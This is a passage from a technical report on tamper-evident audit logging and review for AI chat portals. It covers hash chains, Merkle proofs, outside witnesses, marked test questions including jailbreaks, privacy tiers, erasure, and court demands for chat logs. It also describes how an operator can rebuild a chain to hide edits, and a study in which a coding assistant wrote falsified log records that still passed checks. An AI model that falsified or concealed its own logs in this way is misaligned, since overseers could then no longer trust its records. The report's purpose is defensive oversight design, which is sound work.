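| Buffered in memory | 27,193 | 0.142 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Contents forced to disk | 240 | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms |
| Contents and file details forced to disk | 244 | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms |

Forcing each record to disk cut the rate from about 27,193 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median time per request from 142 microseconds to 16 milliseconds. The prototype writes one record at a time to keep them in order, so adding workers makes each request wait longer without increasing the rate. The median was about 4 milliseconds with one worker, 16 with four and 32 with eight. A single write therefore takes about 4 milliseconds, and with four workers each request spends most of its time waiting for the other three.

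The experiment tested only one simple rule on one computer, with no language model or network. It also assumes that the disk has stored the data when it confirms a write. Beshane acknowledges that the released prototype of RuntimeGuard-AI did not reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper, and rebuilt the system for this test. The figures still help judge whether the wait is acceptable for a portal.

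The portal can almost certainly wait for each record to be written to disk. The invented answer about housing payments took 5.9 seconds, so an extra 16 milliseconds would have added less than 0.3%. Forcing a separate record to disk after each of the portal's seven steps would add 112 milliseconds, or about 2%, which no user would notice. *Janus* (2026), a recording and approval system for AI agents, also added little time in tests with a language model that processed loan applications. The system took roughly 0.1 seconds per application, while the model took between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds.

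Volume could be a problem for a very large portal. If each of the 563,000 registered users of the GOV.UK app asked one question a day, with seven records each, the log would receive about 46 records a second on average and perhaps several times as many at busy hours. Beshane's prototype could handle 242 records a second. Shaw's service, which uses an ordinary database, handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second on one log while returning at least 99% of replies within half a second. The operator could write one record per answer instead of seven, split the log into several, or group many records into each write to disk. Janus, which groups records this way, reached 195,393 records a second with 256 programs writing at once, but that test ran on a virtual disk that may have confirmed some writes too early.

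The operator also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. Shaw's service doesn't give a decision it can't record. The program that requested it can then either block the action or let it go ahead and write a gap marker, a note on its own disk that the action ran without a recorded decision. For a public portal, blocking the answer is usually better, because the user can still read the guidance pages and nobody could investigate an unrecorded answer that proved wrong. A hospital might reasonably let a portal that nurses use at night keep answering during an outage, provided the portal writes a gap marker for every answer.

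Writing the record first creates a smaller, opposite problem, because the log can then hold decisions that never reached the requester. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no reply even though the log held a decision for them, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second limit, when the product's own client software would have timed out. A record written before an answer is sent can show only that the portal was about to send it, so the app's confirmation that it displayed the answer matters here too.

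### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Once the records are safely on disk, somebody with access to the log may still change them. A hash chain makes most such changes visible. Each entry's hash covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the two pieces of data before hashing them. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.

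Suppose the council's log contains three entries about the heating grant, whose real deadline is 31 January. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday 16 January, 17:40: an engineer switches off the date check | 0000 | 8b1f |
| 2 | Friday 16 January, 18:05: the portal tells a resident that applications close on 31 March | 8b1f | c47d |
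| 3 | Monday 19 January, 09:10: the engineer switches the date check back on | c47d | 2e90 |

The resident misses the deadline and complains. To hide the error, a manager changes "31 March" to "31 January" in entry 2. A reviewer's software recomputes the hash of that entry and gets 715a. The hash stored in the log is still c47d, so the software reports a fault in entry 2.

The manager could replace c47d with 715a in entry 2. That entry would then look correct, but entry 3 would still list c47d as its previous hash, so the software would report a break between the two. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a break, because no entry left before entry 3 would have the hash c47d.

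An operator who controls the whole log can hide an edit by recomputing the hashes that follow it. The manager puts 715a into entry 3 as its previous hash and recomputes that entry's hash, which becomes f3b8. The chain then runs unbroken from 0000 through 8b1f and 715a to f3b8, and the reviewer's software detects no error. A longer log would offer little more protection. Janus's checking program verified a log of 100 million entries in just over four minutes on a laptop, so a program could probably rebuild a council's log in far less time.

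The manager can't change a copy of the latest hash that somebody else holds. If the portal had emailed 2e90 to the council's external auditor on Monday evening, the auditor would later find f3b8 at the same entry and know that someone had rewritten the log. With a sound hash function, the manager has no practical way to find a different history that still ends in 2e90.

The outside hash shows that the log was changed but not which entry. To find it, the auditor would need an older backup of the log. A hash from each evening would at least narrow the search to one day. The hash also protects only the entries made before it was sent outside. If the portal sends its latest hash once a night, an operator can rewrite the day's records until then, so a service with serious risks might send one every hour.

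A hash chain alone does not reveal that entries have been removed from the end of the log. If the manager deleted entry 3, entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain. Shaw's crash test produced the same result by accident: the seven lost decisions were the newest ones, and every remaining chain passed its checks. An outside copy of the latest hash and the number of entries would reveal the loss if the portal had sent it after writing the missing entries.

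Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured these blind spots on a log of 10,000 entries. They edited, deleted or swapped entries at ten positions. The hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits, nine of the ten deletions and all the swaps. Both misses were at the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. These figures apply to tampering that leaves the rest of the chain alone. An operator who rebuilt the chain afterwards, as the manager did, would have escaped this check every time.

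Some systems also sign each entry, and the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues has an optional field for the signature. A signature stops an outsider from forging entries, but an operator that holds the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The method combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine destroys each old key, so an attacker who breaks in on Tuesday can't forge Monday's entries. A separate, trusted machine keeps the first key and can use it to check the log. The method protects only entries logged before the break-in, because the attacker controls everything the machine writes afterwards.

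### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

An auditor who wants to check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash has to process every entry after it. For a portal's log, that could mean handling thousands of other people's questions. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records, which form a tree like this:

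```
                  top hash
                /          \
        hash of 1+2      hash of 3+4
         /      \          /      \
     hash 1   hash 2   hash 3   hash 4
        |        |        |        |
     entry 1  entry 2  entry 3  entry 4
```

If anyone changes entry 3, its hash changes, and so do the hash of the pair and the top hash. The operator gives the top hash to outsiders, just as it would give them the latest hash of a chain.

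To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor that entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of hash 4 and the hash of 1+2. The auditor computes hash 3, combines it with hash 4, combines the result with the hash of 1+2, and checks that the final hash matches the top hash received earlier. The auditor does this without seeing entries 1, 2 or 4.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. A log of GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 questions would also need 14 hashes. A resident with a complaint could therefore verify the record of their own answer without receiving anyone else's.

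The resident would need a starting point, which RuntimeGuard-AI's signed receipts could provide. If a portal sent the app a receipt with every answer, a resident who had kept one could challenge the operator to produce the matching record and its inclusion proof. An operator that had deleted the record could not produce it.

A consistency proof is another short list of hashes, and it shows that a newer version of the log begins with exactly the entries that an older version contained. If the council's manager had rewritten entry 2 overnight, the portal could not produce a valid consistency proof between yesterday's top hash and today's. In their 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach built a system around these two kinds of proof. They assumed that the log's operator might be dishonest and that auditors would keep challenging it.

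The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A bank can search these logs for certificates it never requested, such as one for its website that was wrongly issued to a criminal. Zhang notes that the system now covers billions of certificates. In its description of such logs, Google distinguishes between checks that every user's software can make, such as verifying an inclusion proof, and full audits, which require the whole dataset and suit a few specialists. A portal's log has to stay private, but the checking can be divided in the same way, with many people checking their own answers and one or two auditors with special access checking everything.

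Neither a chain nor a tree prevents the operator from keeping two logs. The council could give its external auditor the version in which the portal's answer was "31 March" and give the ombudsman the version in which it was "31 January". Both versions would have valid hashes, so the auditor and the ombudsman would detect the deception only if they compared their top hashes.

Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside party that receives each new top hash, asks for a consistency proof and keeps or publishes the result. Anyone who later examines the log can check it against the witness's copy. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the hash chain and the Merkle tree alone detected none of ten forked logs, while comparison with externally published hashes detected all ten.

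Several recent systems lack this last piece. Janus includes a design for external copies but does not implement it, Zhang's system can export its top hashes but gives reviewers no way to compare them, and Beshane states that RuntimeGuard-AI cannot detect forked logs without an outside observer. For a portal, this may be the least demanding safeguard in the scheme, since one 32-byte hash a day is enough to start with.

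Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. They suggest that a shared transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties already accept an auditor. Most public bodies have an external auditor, so a nightly message to that auditor would be enough, as long as somebody there keeps the hashes and occasionally checks them.

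### Testing the log with marked questions

A tester can check for traces that the portal never wrote by sending marked test questions through it, keeping a separate list of them, and looking for each one in the log. Hashes can't reveal these missing traces.

In a hypothetical test, a council's reviewer sends 200 questions over a week. Each contains a known jailbreak, a fake card number or something else that should trigger a safety event. The log has traces for 194 of them, and the safeguards flagged 150.

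Six questions left no trace because they were not logged. Another 44 were logged, but the safeguards did not flag them. Engineers have to find out where the six missing records went, while the guardrail developers have to study the 44 unflagged questions. A reviewer who had only the log would see 150 flags on 194 traces and would not know about the other six questions.

The six questions without traces are 3% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If live questions lost their traces at the same rate, a portal that had answered 15,000 questions would be missing roughly 200 to 960 traces. The pattern of losses can also suggest a cause. If five of the six fall within the same two minutes, the cause may be a database restart. If all six are follow-up questions, some path through the software may never write a trace.

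Even 200 tests with no losses are compatible with a loss rate of up to 1.5%, by the same rule of three that applied to the red team's repeats. The tests also give little evidence about situations they did not include. The Copilot fault affected only some requests, so a hundred ordinary questions might have missed it. The sample should include long conversations, refusals, rejected card numbers, answers that time out and questions sent while engineers restart part of the system.

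The tester must keep the list outside the portal and record each question's identifier, time and expected result. Shaw's checker uses such a list and matches requests to records by identifier, because clocks can differ. It also checks for duplicate records and records of requests that nobody sent. The identifier is essential for rejected card numbers, since the log should not contain the text.

Shaw also tested the checker itself, using a deliberately weakened database to confirm that the checker would notice a loss. A council could do the same by removing five test traces from a copy of the log and running the comparison on it. If the comparison finds nothing missing, the earlier perfect results are not evidence that the log is complete.

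If the logging software can read a test label, it might treat tests differently, for example by always keeping labelled traces while it samples the rest. The tester should therefore send a few questions through an ordinary user account without a label, and can label the resulting traces afterwards. Until then, these questions will slightly distort the day's statistics.

Between tests, the log may have no entries for hours at night, and a reviewer needs to know whether the portal was quiet or the recorder had stopped. *Agent Authenticator* includes a signed heartbeat, a regular message that shows the recorder is running, and a portal could write a similar entry every minute. But a heartbeat comes only from the recorder, so it can continue normally while the recorder receives nothing from the search index. One test question an hour would check the whole path, including the search index.

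Marked questions are good for detecting accidents that affect many traces. They are nearly useless for catching an operator who removes one embarrassing answer, because the removal is very unlikely to affect a marked question. To detect it, a reviewer needs an independent record, such as the gateway's or the model supplier's, or a user who has kept a receipt.

### Was the record true when the portal wrote it?

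A log can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Dai and colleagues showed this with Aider, a coding assistant. They added a hash chain to its log and made the program write false records as it ran. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, even though the program left out one of the model's replies in 14 of them and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14.

An unaltered log can contain false entries even when nobody intends to deceive. If a portal's software records a timed-out guardrail check as a "pass", the hash chain will preserve that false verdict. RuntimeGuard-AI does not verify the model name, user identity or time that another program supplies, so its signed record can contain errors in any of them. Janus similarly does not verify that a model has read an amount of money correctly. If the model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, every later check in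 the system approves or refuses 4,000.

Reviewers cannot reliably detect alterations by reading the log more closely. Dai and colleagues gave language models and people 115 logs with one careful alteration each, along with the unaltered originals. The best-performing model flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

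A reviewer can compare the portal's log with a record from another component. If the portal's log has "output guardrail: pass" at 18:05 and the model gateway's log shows that the guardrail call never returned, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer can find out which. But if both components copied the verdict from the same faulty code, the logs will agree and every hash in them will be valid, even if the verdict is wrong.

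## How can the log be kept without exposing users?

Comparing the portal's log with the model gateway's makes both easier to trust, but it means two systems store what users typed. The operator has to protect every copy, including those it keeps only to check the others.

In an invented example, a woman asks the benefits portal, "My husband controls our bank account. Can you pay my benefits into one he doesn't know about?" The question contains no name, address or number. In her next messages, she mentions three children and a job at the village school. Each detail fits thousands of people, but together they could identify her to anyone who knows the family. She might be in danger if her husband read the conversation.

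Safety reviewers still sometimes need the text. The search for claimants affected by finding F-137 relied on what users had written, and masking personal details can remove the fact an answer depended on. If a user gives their date of birth and asks when they will get the State Pension, a reviewer who sees only "I was born on [date]" can't tell whether the answer was right. The year alone would often be enough, but the exact day matters for people born near a cutoff date for a change in the pension age.

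### Three levels of access

An operator can limit users' exposure by giving most staff no access to the logged text and a few people access to the full text for a short time. The length of that time would depend on the portal's subject and any legal minimum.

| Level | Content | Purpose | Readers | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Metadata | Times, release identifier, guardrail verdicts, event marks, errors | Counting events, noticing faults, choosing traces for review | Most staff who run the portal | 3 years |
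| 2. Redacted text | Questions and answers with personal details masked, and the retrieved chunks | Checking samples of answers, grading events, finding similar cases | Trained safety reviewers | 2 years |
| 3. Full content | The original conversation and all inputs to the models | Investigating a complaint, a serious event or a redaction error | A named investigator, for one case and a few hours | 90 days, or until an open case closes |

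Even metadata can expose users. Anyone can identify a chunk of a public page from its hash by hashing all the pages and looking for a match. A colleague who saw that an account had retrieved the page on domestic abuse at two in the morning would already know too much about the user. Level 1 should therefore leave out account codes and retrieved chunks.

At level 2, labelled placeholders are more useful than blanks. *govuk_publishing_components*, the documentation for a code library used on GOV.UK, describes software that replaces an email address with "[email]" and some visa application references with "[gwf number]". A portal could also number its placeholders, so that "[person 1] wants to give a house to [person 2]" still makes sense.

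Redacted text is not anonymous. Software that redacts by fixed patterns would leave the woman's question about the bank account unchanged. A language model would recognise more names and places, but a jailbreak attempt contains instructions written for a language model, and the redacting model might follow them. Level 2 therefore needs trained readers and a way for them to report text that the software should have masked.

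To open a trace at level 3, an investigator gives its identifier and a reason, and another person approves the request. The software then opens the trace for a few hours and records the approval and each reading in the audit trail. If a user seems to be in immediate danger, the investigator can read first and seek approval afterwards. Someone also has to check the list of readings regularly, or it will be useful only after a leak.

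Software can search the full text without showing it to anyone. In the F-137 case, it could have searched the 2,100 traces and returned the identifiers of the 70 that matched. The reviewer could have read those 70 traces in redacted form and requested the full text of only the four harmful answers.

OpenAI plans stricter limits on human review for ChatGPT. According to *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), automated systems will detect safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, may reach a small team of vetted reviewers. On a portal, this approach would catch attacks better than wrong answers. LITRG's question about giving a house to a sister involved no threat or misuse, so an operator would probably find that kind of error only if someone read ordinary traces.

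### How long should the text last?

The retention period should depend on how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose a landlord asked GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 about tax on that year's rent. The online tax return for that year is due by 31 January 2028, about 20 months later, and any penalty would come after that. GDS keeps conversations for 12 months, so it would delete its copy before the landlord discovered the error. The table's two-year period for redacted text would cover this case. A portal about bus times could delete its text after a few weeks.

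Existing services differ widely in how long they keep chats. Stony Brook University's *Understanding Gemini Chat Retention* tells staff and students that their chats with Google's Gemini remain for 18 months and that nobody can delete them individually. OpenAI normally removes a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days, and for some business customers it stores no prompts or answers.

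### What GOV.UK Chat keeps

GDS keeps questions, answers and the details of each model response in one main encrypted store for 12 months, according to its transparency record of October 2025. AI team members who monitor and analyse the service can read the data if they have permission, and GDS logs all access to the administrative website. The record doesn't mention a redacted version for routine review.

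The Government Digital Service (GDS) is more open with its GOV.UK website analytics, which all its staff can see by default, according to *GOV.UK GA4 (BigQuery export)*. A similar default would be reasonable for a portal's daily totals, but not for individual traces.

GDS wrote its full privacy notice of 7 October 2025 for people testing the service on iPhones. Under that notice, GDS keeps both conversations and analytics for 12 months and uses a code from GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in system, to group each person's questions. GDS has probably revised the notice since then. In November 2026, its introductory page for the service described it as available to users of the app and didn't mention a test. Freelance Informer's *Self-employed*, published after the launch, quotes slightly different wording from the notice but gives the same 12 months.

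Some users may think that clearing a chat deletes every copy. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells them that this "will remove your previous messages", but GDS keeps its own copy for the full 12 months. The woman in the invented example could clear the chat before her husband picked up her phone, unaware that GDS still had a copy. A line beside the button could say when GDS will delete it.

Users can also opt out of having GDS analyse their data. According to *govuk-chat* in February 2026, the app team passes on each request, and Chat's developers run a command that deletes that user's data from BigQuery, the analysis service. They do this by hand for each user because they expect few requests. The instructions mention only BigQuery, so the main copy of the conversation presumably stays for the usual period. Staff can overlook a request, so a portal that handles opt-outs manually should record each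 request and each deletion, and someone should compare the two lists.

A copy of a conversation made for analysis can outlast the original. Google Cloud's "data agents" answer questions about an organisation's own data. When someone deletes a conversation, it disappears from view at once, and Google finishes erasing it within 63 days. But if the organisation has turned on conversation logging, another copy of each question and answer stays in BigQuery until the organisation deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the organisation has set.

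### What pattern checks miss

GDS's terms and conditions describe GOV.UK Chat's pattern check as removing personal data, but the system rejects the whole question before storing it.

Pattern matching works for data with a recognisable shape. It won't catch "my neighbour Colin in the flat above", and a rule for sixteen digits in a row would miss an American Express card number, which has fifteen. Checking one message at a time also misses users who identify themselves over several messages, as the woman with the bank account did over five.

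The same rules block harmless text. A proposal for Drupal, *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins*, reports that patterns alone often block legitimate AI responses by mistaking other text for card numbers or bank details. It suggests adding the Luhn check, which uses the last digit of a card number to test the others. One in ten random sixteen-digit strings passes this test, so adding it would avoid blocking about nine in ten of the unrelated numbers that match the pattern. But the filter would also miss a real card number with one mistyped digit, and the portal would then store the fifteen correct digits.

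Rejecting the whole question protects the user but deprives reviewers of evidence. Suppose a tenant writes, "I have to be out by Friday, what can I do?" and pastes a sixteen-digit reference from a court letter. The portal rejects the question as containing a card number. The reviewer sees only that the card rule matched and can't tell that the refusal was a mistake or that the tenant was about to lose their home.

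The portal could store the question with the card number masked, but people who type a card number may well include a name or address too, and the portal has just told them that it rejected their question. A safer entry would contain only the rule, its version, the time and whether the user's next question was accepted. If many people give up after the card rule stops them, developers can test the rule with invented reference numbers.

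Rejected text may also survive elsewhere, such as in a web server's error log. An engineer can check for this with one of the marked test questions from the completeness test, using a fake card number. After the portal rejects the number, the engineer searches every log and analysis table for it.

### How to erase an answer without breaking the chain

A user's right to have data erased seems to conflict with a log that nobody may alter, because removing the text of an old answer from a hash chain would look like tampering. The operator can avoid the conflict by never putting the text in the chain. For each trace, the portal takes four steps:

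1. It generates a random value, r, of 256 bits and a separate encryption key.
2. It computes a commitment, a hash that covers both r and the text.
3. It encrypts r and the text together, stores the result outside the chain and puts the key in a different system.
4. It adds an entry to the chain with the time, a random trace identifier and the commitment.

The second step is this calculation, with the same notation as for the hash chain:

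commitment = H(r ‖ text)

The commitment makes any later change to the text detectable without revealing the text itself. As long as the encrypted text is kept, a reviewer can decrypt it, recompute the commitment and compare the result with the entry in the chain. If the council's manager changed "31 March" to "31 January" in the stored answer, the two values would differ.

When the resident asks for erasure, the operator deletes the encrypted text and its key. The entry in the chain stays the same, so every later hash is still valid. The operator then adds an entry with the date of the erasure, the reason for it and the person who approved it.

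Deleting the key matters because old backups may still contain the encrypted text, which nobody can read without the key. The keys therefore can't be in the same backups. The redacted version and any copy in an analysis service need the same treatment. The table that links accounts to trace identifiers should also be kept outside the chain. Otherwise, the chain would still show that this resident had asked something at 18:05.

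### Why a plain hash can be guessed

Without the random value, someone could use the chain to recover what the operator had erased. British mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most a billion of them. If the chain contained a plain hash of one number, a computer that tries ten million hashes a second could test all billion in 100 seconds and find the match. The same method works for a common question or a standard refusal.

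With r in the calculation, an attacker who tries the right phone number can't confirm it without also guessing r's 256 random bits, which is not feasible. But r has to stay secret, because if the portal wrote it next to the commitment, the attacker could include it in every attempt and would again need only 100 seconds. The portal encrypts r together with the text, so r becomes unreadable once the key is gone.

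The benefits portal's record includes one hash of the draft that the guardrail approved and another of the text that went to the app, and someone could work out the answer from these hashes. The portal can prevent this by adding the same secret random value, r, to both texts before hashing them. The hashes will still match whenever the two texts match.

An operator could also misuse erasure by deleting an embarrassing answer and recording the deletion as a user's request. To make this harder, each erasure entry should cite the original request, and someone outside the portal team, such as the data protection officer, should keep the requests. An auditor can then check a sample of erasures against them.

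Users may not realise that erasing a conversation destroys evidence they might need for a complaint, so the operator should warn them first. The portal could also offer a receipt containing the text and r. The user could later use it to recompute the commitment and show what the portal had told them, even though the operator no longer had the text.

### Courts can demand the log

An operator's access rules apply to its staff, but a court can order the operator to keep or hand over the data it has. After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, the newspaper and other plaintiffs sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence.

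In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer conversations indefinitely, including deleted ones. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reports that this duty ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company still held some data from April to September in a separate system for legal purposes. The order never affected business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI had stored nothing for them.

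The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations. OpenAI reports that they first asked for 1.4 billion and later for 20 million, which it chose at random from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and provide only the relevant conversations, but the Times refused. On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders to produce all 20 million in de-identified form. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that the magistrate judge had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

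OpenAI has since complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes masking private information and limiting what the Times can copy or print. This account comes from a party to the case that opposed the order throughout. The ruling also concerns a restricted group of lawyers and consultants, so it is not evidence that de-identified chats would be safe to publish.

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered".

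The news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI on 9 July. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing, for two years, tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, add that the plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay their legal fees for trying to obtain the evidence. Press reports up to early November mention no decision on this request. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in the main case.

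A British portal would come before different courts, but GDS's privacy notice also allows data sharing under a court order. A portal should therefore be able to suspend deletion for particular traces without suspending it for everyone. It also needs a list of every place where it keeps logs, because data in a forgotten store won't be deleted. If somebody accused the operator of destroying evidence, the erasure entries in the chain would help by showing the date and reason for each deletion.

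### Logs can leak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

If DeepSeek had encrypted each conversation with a separate key and kept the keys in another system, an outsider who opened the database would have found unreadable text. Disk encryption, which many services use, protects the data if somebody steals the disk, but it would not have helped here because a running database decrypts the data for anyone with access.

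### Would it be better to keep less?

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says the dispute over ChatGPT's logs raises the question of why OpenAI has so many. He argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data, and that nobody should keep data for longer than they need it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) puts the number of logs OpenAI holds in the tens of billions.

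The lawsuit and the DeepSeek leak support Kriger's view, since nobody can demand or steal a conversation that no longer exists. Storing conversations may also discourage people from asking questions. Freelance Informer quotes an App Store reviewer who complained that signing in to the GOV.UK app makes every interaction traceable. One comment is weak evidence, but people with a debt or a violent partner have good reason to worry about being traced.

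However, an operator that kept no text could not have found the four claimants whom the benefits portal had told not to report a job. The claimants might have learned of the error only when the department demanded repayment, and they would have had no record to support their account. Deletion can also protect an operator that gave bad advice, so a short retention period is not always a sign of concern for users.

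The three levels reduce the amount of full text stored while keeping the evidence. At roughly 300 questions a day, the rate of GOV.UK Chat's first weeks in the app, a 12-month store holds about 110,000 questions in full. With the periods in the table, the portal would hold 27,000 in full, not counting open cases, and another 192,000 only as redacted text. If everything leaked, the three levels would expose fewer recognisable questions than the 12-month store, provided redaction had failed on less than about four in ten of the 192,000. An operator should measure that failure rate on a sample before relying on the longer period for redacted text, and shorten the period if the rate is high.

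The operator could also let users decide, in some cases, how long their conversations are kept. With a "keep this answer" button, the landlord could save the advice about rent until the tax return was due, and the woman with the bank account could have her conversation erased the same day.

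## How do reviewers use the log to find and fix problems?

Storing conversations puts users at some risk, and the operator gains little from it unless somebody reads the log. Reviewers usually read it because an alert has fired, a scheduled sample is due or a user has complained.

| Review | Who reviews | What they see | Decision they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent response to an alert | The engineer on duty, with a safety lead on call | Metadata and a few redacted traces | Whether to keep the portal running, restrict it or switch it off, and why |
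| Routine sampling | Trained safety reviewers and experts in the subject | Redacted questions and answers, the chunks and the current guidance | A grade for each answer, and whether to open a finding |
| Reconstruction after a complaint | A named investigator who did not build the portal | The full trace for that case and redacted traces of similar answers | What happened, how many people it reached, the remedy and who approved it |

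### Urgent response to an alert

Suppose that at 21:10 on a Saturday, the benefits portal alerts the engineer on duty that its output guardrail has timed out on most drafts for ten minutes. The engineer should first compare the number of answers sent with the number of completed checks to see whether users are reading unchecked answers. If the portal has failed closed, users are getting refusals but can still read the guidance pages. If it has failed open, the engineer should switch it off before looking for the cause.

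Rolling back to an earlier release is often the quickest repair, but it can undo other work. Rolling back from release 48 to release 46 would bring back the weakness described in finding F-137, which took the developers two releases to fix. A rollback also doesn't change the document index, so it can't remove an outdated chunk.

The engineer records what they knew at the time, what they did and why, and who may reverse the decision. A decision to do nothing needs an entry too, because a colleague may get the same alert the next night. On Monday, a safety reviewer reads the answers that went out unchecked and revises the provisional severity level.

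The engineer also has to know who to call. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, the service has different escalation routes from other GOV.UK applications because a team outside the GOV.UK programme built and maintains it. The team keeps those routes in a separate Google document, which an engineer on duty at night would want to have open within a minute or two.

Some technical faults can also leave gaps in the log. The Government Digital Service has seen its slow-response alert fire when the service's database was offline. A portal with its database offline may be unable to write its log. The engineer should note when the outage began and ended so that later reviewers know why there are no traces for that period.

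### Routine sampling

Alerts cover only faults that software can recognise. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested general-purpose language models on questions about government services. It found them generally accurate, but some answers were significantly wrong, and every model had a "long tail" of errors. Reviewers will find such errors only if they regularly read answers that nobody has complained about.

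Checking logged answers for errors is tedious, and people are not very good at it. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) compares finding errors in fluent AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photo. A review screen can help by placing each claim in the answer beside the passage it cites and the current version of the page. The operator can also include a few answers with planted errors. If reviewers catch only eight in ten of these, they are probably missing some of the real errors too.

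Software should choose the sample at random, because reviewers who choose for themselves tend to pick short or interesting conversations. It should sample the answers that automatic checks have flagged separately from those they haven't. A hypothetical month of 100,000 answers shows why. In this example, a "bad" answer is one that a reviewer would mark as a safety event.

| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Bad among those reviewed | Estimated bad answers in the group |
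|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 392 |

The estimated total is 992 bad answers, of which the flags caught 600:

share caught = 600 ÷ (600 + 392) ≈ 60%

An operator that reviewed only flagged answers would find the 600 but miss the other 392. It would probably also underrate its flags, since 70% of the flagged answers turned out to be fine.

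The 60% figure is very uncertain because it depends on two bad answers. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 500, by the Wilson method, runs from 0.11% to 1.45%. Among 98,000 answers, that means about 110 to 1,420 bad ones. If the estimate of 600 flagged bad answers is right, the flags caught between 30% and 85% of the total. The estimate of 600 also has an interval, from about 480 to 730, which widens the range a little.

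The claim "our flags catch 60% of bad answers" is less reliable than a manager would reasonably assume. If next month's sample contained three bad answers instead of two, the estimate would fall to about 51%, even if the portal had not changed.

A larger sample narrows the estimate, but slowly. If reviewers read 5,000 unflagged answers and found 20 bad ones, the flags' share would lie between about 50% and 70%. At five minutes an answer, this would take more than 400 hours, compared with about 42 hours for the original 500.

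Reviewers could instead read more answers on the topics where mistakes harm users most. Suppose they took 400 of the sample from 20,000 unflagged answers about appeals and payments, and 100 from the other 78,000. Each bad answer found in the first group would then have to count as 50 in the estimate, and each one in the second as 780. The operator would learn more about answers on appeals and payments, but the estimate for the second group would become much less stable, because one more bad answer in the sample would raise it by 780.

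The most useful step may be to read the two unflagged bad answers closely. If both repeated an outdated page, the developers have learned that their flags don't detect outdated pages, even though the 60% figure is uncertain.

### What do automated judges add?

An automated judge is a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Many portals will use one to decide which answers to flag, because it can grade all 100,000 overnight.

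GDS uses judges to score factual precision, factual recall, relevancy and groundedness. Precision is the share of the answer's facts that are right, and recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer includes. If an ideal answer about rental income contains five facts, and the portal gives four of them and no other facts, the answer has 100% precision and 80% recall.

A judge of this kind typically splits an answer into separate claims and compares them with a model answer written by an expert. The comparison can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the facts. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (myndrws, 2025) describes testing a chatbot with RAGAS, a set of evaluation tools that works this way. The developers often saw good answers get poor scores, apparently because they differed in length from the model answers. If the expert wrote one sentence and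 the chatbot wrote six, for example, the judge may find no match for five true statements and count them all as errors.

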